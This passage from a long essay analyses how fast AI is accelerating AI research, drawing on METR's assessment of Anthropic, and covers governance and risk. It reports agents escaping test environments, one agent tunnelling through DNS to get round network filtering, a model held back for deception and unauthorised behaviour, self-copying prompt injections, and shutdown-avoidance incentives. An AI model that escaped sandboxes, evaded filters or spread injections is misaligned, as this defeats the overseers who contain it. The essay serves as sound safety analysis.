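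"What comes after AGI?" proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early data to predict when self-improvement will level off. Early data may not be precise enough for this. In the three cases of the doubling table, software would be 4.5, 4.0 or 3.7 times better after two years. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2-fold to 6-fold in one year, so an observer could easily mistake one case for another. The difference would be obvious after ten doublings, but in the accelerating case the model's singularity would then be less than two years away.

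## What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed early data on self-improvement come from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent eleven weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The finding excludes work that is hard to grade, so it does not mean that all research progress doubled in speed.

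### How METR made the estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

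METR did not try any unreleased models, but it saw their benchmark scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it. If a model reaches staff in March and the public in June, using public launch dates makes progress look three months late. It also leaves out any model the company never releases.

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

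| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how much the result depends on the method, for instance on the assumed spread of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

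The 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Suppose that before October 2025 the industry gained 10 points a year and Anthropic gained only 8. If Anthropic then gained 15 points a year, its new pace would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but 1.5 times the industry's. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

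Most of the METR team settled on a doubling, based partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have reached only 1.2 without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

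Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. The argument concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute in the final training run. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

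software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI triples the effective labour and the company also triples its research compute, so progress triples. The extra labour alone would have raised progress 1.8-fold, so AI directly accounts for about 40% of the increase. One could also credit AI with the rest, because the company bought the extra compute to keep up with it. But the distinction matters for the fourth path, because a loop that needs three times the chips for each such gain will soon reach the limits on spending.

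In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) quantifies Linch's point that AI must have sped up researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

- Better algorithms have to make up for training compute that grows no faster than before. With Genewein's factors, doubling the pace would turn 11.25-fold yearly growth into 127-fold. Compute still supplies 3.75 of that, so algorithms must supply 34, slightly more than three years' worth of threefold gains. Cotra assumes they improve two to three times as fast as before.
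- Experiments need compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes how well this fits, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, and in a METR trial in 2025, programmers thought it had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because the company counted a missing answer as a no.

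### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removal. METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but outsiders could have debated what it showed.

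Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers have to take that finding largely on trust.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing acceleration, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and investors will pay more for a company whose product helps build its own successor. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures on AI-written code were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public. Evidence of acceleration also supports its chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

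But in August Anthropic said in its published risk report that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

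### Why 90% of the code is not a tenfold speed-up

According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure doesn't measure how long the work took or what the code was worth.

Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a program by hand. If Claude writes 90% of it, and the engineer spends one hour writing the rest and six hours giving instructions and reviewing, the job takes seven hours and is done 1.4 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that review is a constraint at Anthropic.

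The amount of code is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company itself wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert it into a speed-up, in a note with which some colleagues disagree:

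1. Coding took about half of a researcher's time before AI. If the other half of the work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research output.
2. Research also needs compute. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, 2.8^0.55 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8.

AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable jobs. Correcting for that cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the overall speed-up to about 1.5. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as a tool that draws a project's schedule, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. However, Kwa's calculation may understate the speed-up because it leaves out any help with work other than coding.

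### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the research

The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

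By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The grade depends on who is in charge of a task, and that can change without the task getting done any faster. Even if the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, output per person would rise only by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Faster work on the remaining tasks could add more, but the index doesn't measure that. AECI scores had also been rising faster since October 2025, months before Claude led even 1% of the work, so the timing doesn't match a speed-up either. Since Claude does the grading, an error in how it grades its own role would affect the whole index.

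### Three futures that look alike today

A doubling shows that something has changed, and METR's evidence makes AI a likely cause. It doesn't show that the loop in the fourth path is getting stronger. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and has risen 20 in the past year. At least three patterns fit:

| Points gained since October 2025 | By October 2026 | By April 2027 | By October 2027 | By October 2028 |
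|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain, then the old pace | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Steady gain at twice the old pace | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Self-reinforcing gain, with the pace doubling every year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 140 |

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a first-year gain of 15 to 28 points. With errors that large, the April 2027 figures might not be enough to tell the patterns apart, but the October 2028 figures almost certainly would be.

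A single unusually large model could produce a one-time gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's big step forward in spring 2026, and suggests that later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued as before. The newer internal models make that argument harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

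A new training method can raise the pace of progress without making it keep accelerating, and reasoning models are a precedent. After the first ones appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

Several kinds of data would help to tell a self-reinforcing gain from the other two:

- Scores for internal models over the next year or two, dated by when staff could first use them. If the pace keeps rising, a single jump can't explain it.
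- Each company's spending on research compute and staff. A rising pace with a fixed stock of chips would be much stronger evidence for the loop than the same pace with three times the chips.
- The help that each new model gives to researchers, compared with the previous one on the same projects. By Cotra's reasoning, a pace that stays at twice the old one could conceal AI that helps more every month while ideas get harder to find.

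The third is the hardest to get. The cleanest test would have some researchers work without AI, but METR had to give up a trial of this kind because programmers no longer wanted to work that way. Benchmarks are becoming less useful as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

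High scores may not carry over to open-ended work either. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its office. *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How forecasters read the evidence

On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

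METR's finding is part of the reason, but Patel's main argument comes from mathematics, where AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems yet shows little sign of asking deep questions of its own. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI researchers mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Persistence and wide reading might be enough for that. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a recipe whose benefits appear only at large scale may need an expensive training run.

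Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar exercise by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both assume compounding, which the data can't yet confirm. Still, the finding surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who dismissed fast scenarios because AI had barely affected research now have a much weaker case.

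The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that the wait will be decades rather than years, partly because better software depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers' ideas. METR's finding doesn't refute this. If Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration came from extra research compute, progress could slow again once companies can't add chips as quickly.

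## The risks the essay names and those it leaves out

If AI research keeps accelerating, companies and governments will have less time to deal with its dangers. According to its online description, Genewein's essay explores the risks of moving from AGI to ASI, but none of its eight headings is about them. Genewein raises them where they affect the argument: false information, manipulation and collusion in groups of agents, evaluation that falls behind AI's abilities, pressure on jobs and institutions, and economic and geopolitical competition.

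The longer report covers these dangers in more detail, mostly as things that could slow AI down. Evaluation and deliberate slowdown now each have their own part, though summaries of the June version didn't list evaluation among the frictions. Loss of human control comes up mainly in a discussion of what goals an ASI might pursue. The research agenda at the end has 42 questions in seven groups. Safety, alignment and society share the last group, which has five questions.

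Genewein and colleagues explain that they give safety so little space in order to concentrate on technology. They assume that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, well enough even after AGI, though they call this "by no means a given". They also leave many questions about human welfare outside the report's scope, such as how people could keep their autonomy and dignity in a world with AGI.

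"What comes after AGI?" mostly calls for research. It recommends permanent organisations that forecast AI progress and build better tests, and regular measurements of how much AI research is done by AI. The aim is for governments and other institutions to be able to respond in time, but the essay leaves open what the response should be.

### False information in groups of agents

One of the report's questions is how groups of agents can resist "epistemic hijacking" and the spread of falsehoods. Another is how a group of people and far more intelligent AI systems could recover from an error that the people might not notice. AI referees and whistleblowers, like those at the simulated mathematics conference, would also have to withstand collusion and "persuasion cascades", in which each agent gives in because others already have.

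In September, OpenAI demonstrated a related danger, prompt injections that copy themselves, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads, such as a line on a web page telling it to send someone a password. A self-copying injection also makes the agent repeat the instruction in its own output, where other agents read it. This happened only in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effect on the outside world.

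Whether such an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read each message and what share of them obey it. Suppose three agents read each compromised agent's output. If 40% of them obey, each compromised agent compromises 1.2 others on average, and the instruction spreads. If 30% obey, the average is 0.9, and the instruction dies out. But if 30 agents read each message, the instruction spreads when more than 1 in 30 obey. The third path makes this problem harder because it relies on fast communication within large groups of agents, often copies with the same weaknesses.

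### Institutions and competition between states

The main concern about work in the report is that income and influence could shift from people who work to people who own capital, which might undermine the social contract. The report also discusses how automated research would affect science. If AI wrote ten times as many papers and the number of human reviewers stayed the same, journals would have to review each paper less carefully, reject most without reading them or rely on AI referees.

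On competition, the report draws on work by Allan Dafoe, one of its authors. States that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence, whatever the technologies do to human welfare. Dafoe calls this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". If two countries start with equal economies and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 4% a year while the other stays at 2%, the first economy will be almost twice as large as the second after 35 years.

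This explains long stretches of history better than it predicts the next few years. A government that slows AI down for two years won't disappear as a result. Governments feel pressure to keep up mostly because they fear a rival will gain a decisive lead, and inspections or agreements can reduce that fear.

### Loss of human control

Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a job, and there is a 10% chance that someone will shut it down first. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch.

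The report calls this "a technical problem with known theoretical solutions". One proposal is to give an agent that is shut down the reward it would have expected from finishing its task. Shutting down and finishing are then worth the same to the agent, so it has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to keep it working. The method also requires designers to write the agent's goals as a formula, which nobody can do for a language model. Genewein and colleagues concede that turning such theory into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge.

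They also discuss "oracles", AI systems that answer questions but take no other action. Even an oracle trained only to predict well could do harm, because it can make its predictions come true. If an oracle predicted a bank's collapse and depositors trusted it, they would withdraw their money, which might cause the collapse. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer agents that act without constant supervision.

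Two of the DeepMind Institute's launch essays deal with control more directly than Genewein's does. Shah and Dragan want developers to keep AI reasoning readable, though that reasoning can mislead, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

The capability tests that Hassabis proposes are useful against misuse, since they can show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They provide less evidence about whether the model will stay within its instructions, which was the problem with a model that OpenAI held back in September.

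### Misuse and concentration of power

The report mentions criminal, military and political misuse mainly as events that could provoke a slowdown. But its forecast of falling costs makes misuse a larger concern. One of its examples of what anyone might one day do for a few dollars is a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the software that runs most servers, and drafted repairs for them. An attacker could run the same search and skip the repairs. A search that cost $100,000 today would cost about $98 in five years if the price fell fourfold every year. High prices now keep many attackers out, and defenders would need other protection once prices fell.

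Concentration of power gets even less attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which the report cites for its growth estimates, treats it as one of ten "grand challenges". The list also includes AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and value lock-in, which would fix one group's values in place for a very long time.

The report assumes that alignment will be solved, but this danger would remain, because an AI that reliably does what its owner intends makes that owner more powerful, whoever it is. A government that wants to jail its opponents needs police officers, clerks and judges, some of whom may refuse. AI systems doing these jobs might obey every order unless their developers had trained them to refuse some.

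MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which problems people could leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve. Some problems arise too early for that, and the chance to act on others passes too soon. For instance, a small group that had already used AI to seize power would decide what the superintelligence worked on.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the shelved model

The last bottleneck listed in the report is a deliberate slowdown. According to the report, accidents, misuse or a public backlash would create pressure to slow down, and competition would work against it. OpenAI faced both pressures between August and November 2026.

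On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring software would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they would have to stop the run.

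The next incident came on 20 September, when an agent was working on an information-search task in a closed training environment. It used its built-in search tool and tried without success to reach a search engine directly. Then it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Networks often allow DNS requests even when they block everything else. A program can hide a question in the website name it looks up, and a server set up for this purpose can hide the answer in its reply. The agent used DNS to reach a public chatbot outside the environment.

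北京商报 reports that the monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. At 50 tokens a second, an agent can write 54,000 tokens in 18 minutes, so it can do a lot before even a quick human response. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but it still stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running.

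The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI planned a new run with more safeguards instead of restarting the one in which the agent had escaped, even though that run's training already penalised such behaviour. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

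On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model also showed more deception. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

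Safety problems can therefore slow a leading company down even when no law requires it to. They can also make a more capable model less useful, which fits Genewein and colleagues' view that alignment difficulties may hold back capabilities directly. But the slowdown was small, since the two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and covered only part of the company's work.

### Why companies find it hard to slow down together

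OpenAI's rivals did not pause when it did. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, Anthropic had taken steps similar to OpenAI's after its own models broke out of test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

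The leading companies had also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a milder word than "pausing". Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI was so short of compute at the time that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of compute loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

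A simple game shows when a joint statement might be enough. Suppose two companies can each pause or carry on. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If both carry on, each gets 1, and a company that pauses alone gets 0. What matters is the reward for carrying on alone:

- If it is 2 points, a company does better by pausing whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. A public promise could create enough trust.
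- If it is 4 points, a company does better by carrying on whatever the other does. Only inspections and penalties could change that.

Altman's call for a joint pause suggests the first case, while the commercial value of leading the market suggests the second. A company that carries on while its rivals pause gains little in 11 days but could gain a lot in two years, so short pauses are weak evidence that companies would agree to a long one.

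### Whether a block on one path moves effort to another

Genewein argues that an obstacle on one path can shift effort to the others. The report similarly says that AI would stall at exactly the human level only if several frictions turned out to be hard barriers. If this is right, a rule aimed at a single path may achieve little.

If a law kept training runs at their present size, effective compute per run would still rise a thousandfold in about 6.3 years with algorithms improving threefold a year, compared with three years at the tenfold rate. The real delay would probably be longer, because some algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale.

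Companies could use the spare chips to run more agents. But the extra agents might not make up for everything lost on the first path, because the output of today's teams grows more slowly than their size.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much three kinds of limit would slow each path.

| Limit on | Larger models | New kinds of AI | Groups of agents | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
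| The size of training runs | A lot | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat |
| The number of AI chips | A lot | Somewhat | A lot | A lot |
| AI agents' work on AI research | Somewhat | Somewhat | Little | A lot |

A limit on chips affects every path because all of them need compute. New kinds of AI are the hardest to restrict because a researcher can have an idea without any chips, although testing it at large scale takes many. OpenAI's September pause was similarly broad for its newest models, covering both training and tool use.

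Even when a limit affects all the paths, the work can move to another company or country, and Genewein and colleagues warn that it may go to places with weaker rules. Chips are easier to track than ideas because few companies can make the most advanced chips, but limiting them would still require the countries involved to cooperate.

The belief that AI will find a way round every obstacle can also discourage people from trying to control it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The report is more careful. It allows that progress may stop before AGI and counts regulation among the things that could delay ASI. But researchers at a company competing to build such systems have an obvious interest in the view that nobody can stop their development.

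### New state laws and Britain's proposed compact

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the law gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

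OpenAI published its account of the DNS incident five days after it happened. If the incident had counted as critical and OpenAI had told nobody sooner, the timing would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. These requirements give outsiders more information and more ways to check on developers, which could support a later decision to slow development, but the requirements themselves don't limit its pace.

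On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could address the fear that rules in one country only help another. Genewein and colleagues call agreement on that scale an elusive and "perhaps unrealistic" target.

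### Waiting for control and the cost of delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think governments should prevent superintelligence until people know how to control it. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also helped to write a shorter statement of the case, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*. It has four premises:

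1. AI ability doesn't stop at the human level. In the game of Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.
2. An ASI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. An ASI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Bensinger and colleagues conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds ASI with methods like today's, and that only an aggressive enough policy response can prevent it. The risk remains alarming even if their premises are uncertain, since someone who thought each of the four premises 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the risk at about 41%.

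Genewein and colleagues largely accept the first premise and set the third aside by assuming that researchers will solve alignment. The DNS incident gives the third premise some support, because the agent broke out even though its training penalised such behaviour. The agent was still trying to complete its assigned search, though, and OpenAI's monitors caught it within minutes. The incident shows that training doesn't reliably make an agent respect limits, but it is much weaker evidence that a future system would have goals of its own that conflict with human survival.

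Other people stress the harm a delay would do. The report mentions slower advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, and adds that these losses could destabilise societies. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths.

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If one counts only lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. For comparison, Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years.

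This makes a strong case for delay, provided people use the extra time to make AI safer. If a careful company stops while a less careful one catches up, the delay could increase the risk. A pause can also fix one problem and leave a deeper one unsolved. Cutting off live internet access made it harder for OpenAI's agents to escape during training, but it doesn't explain why one of them kept looking for a way out.
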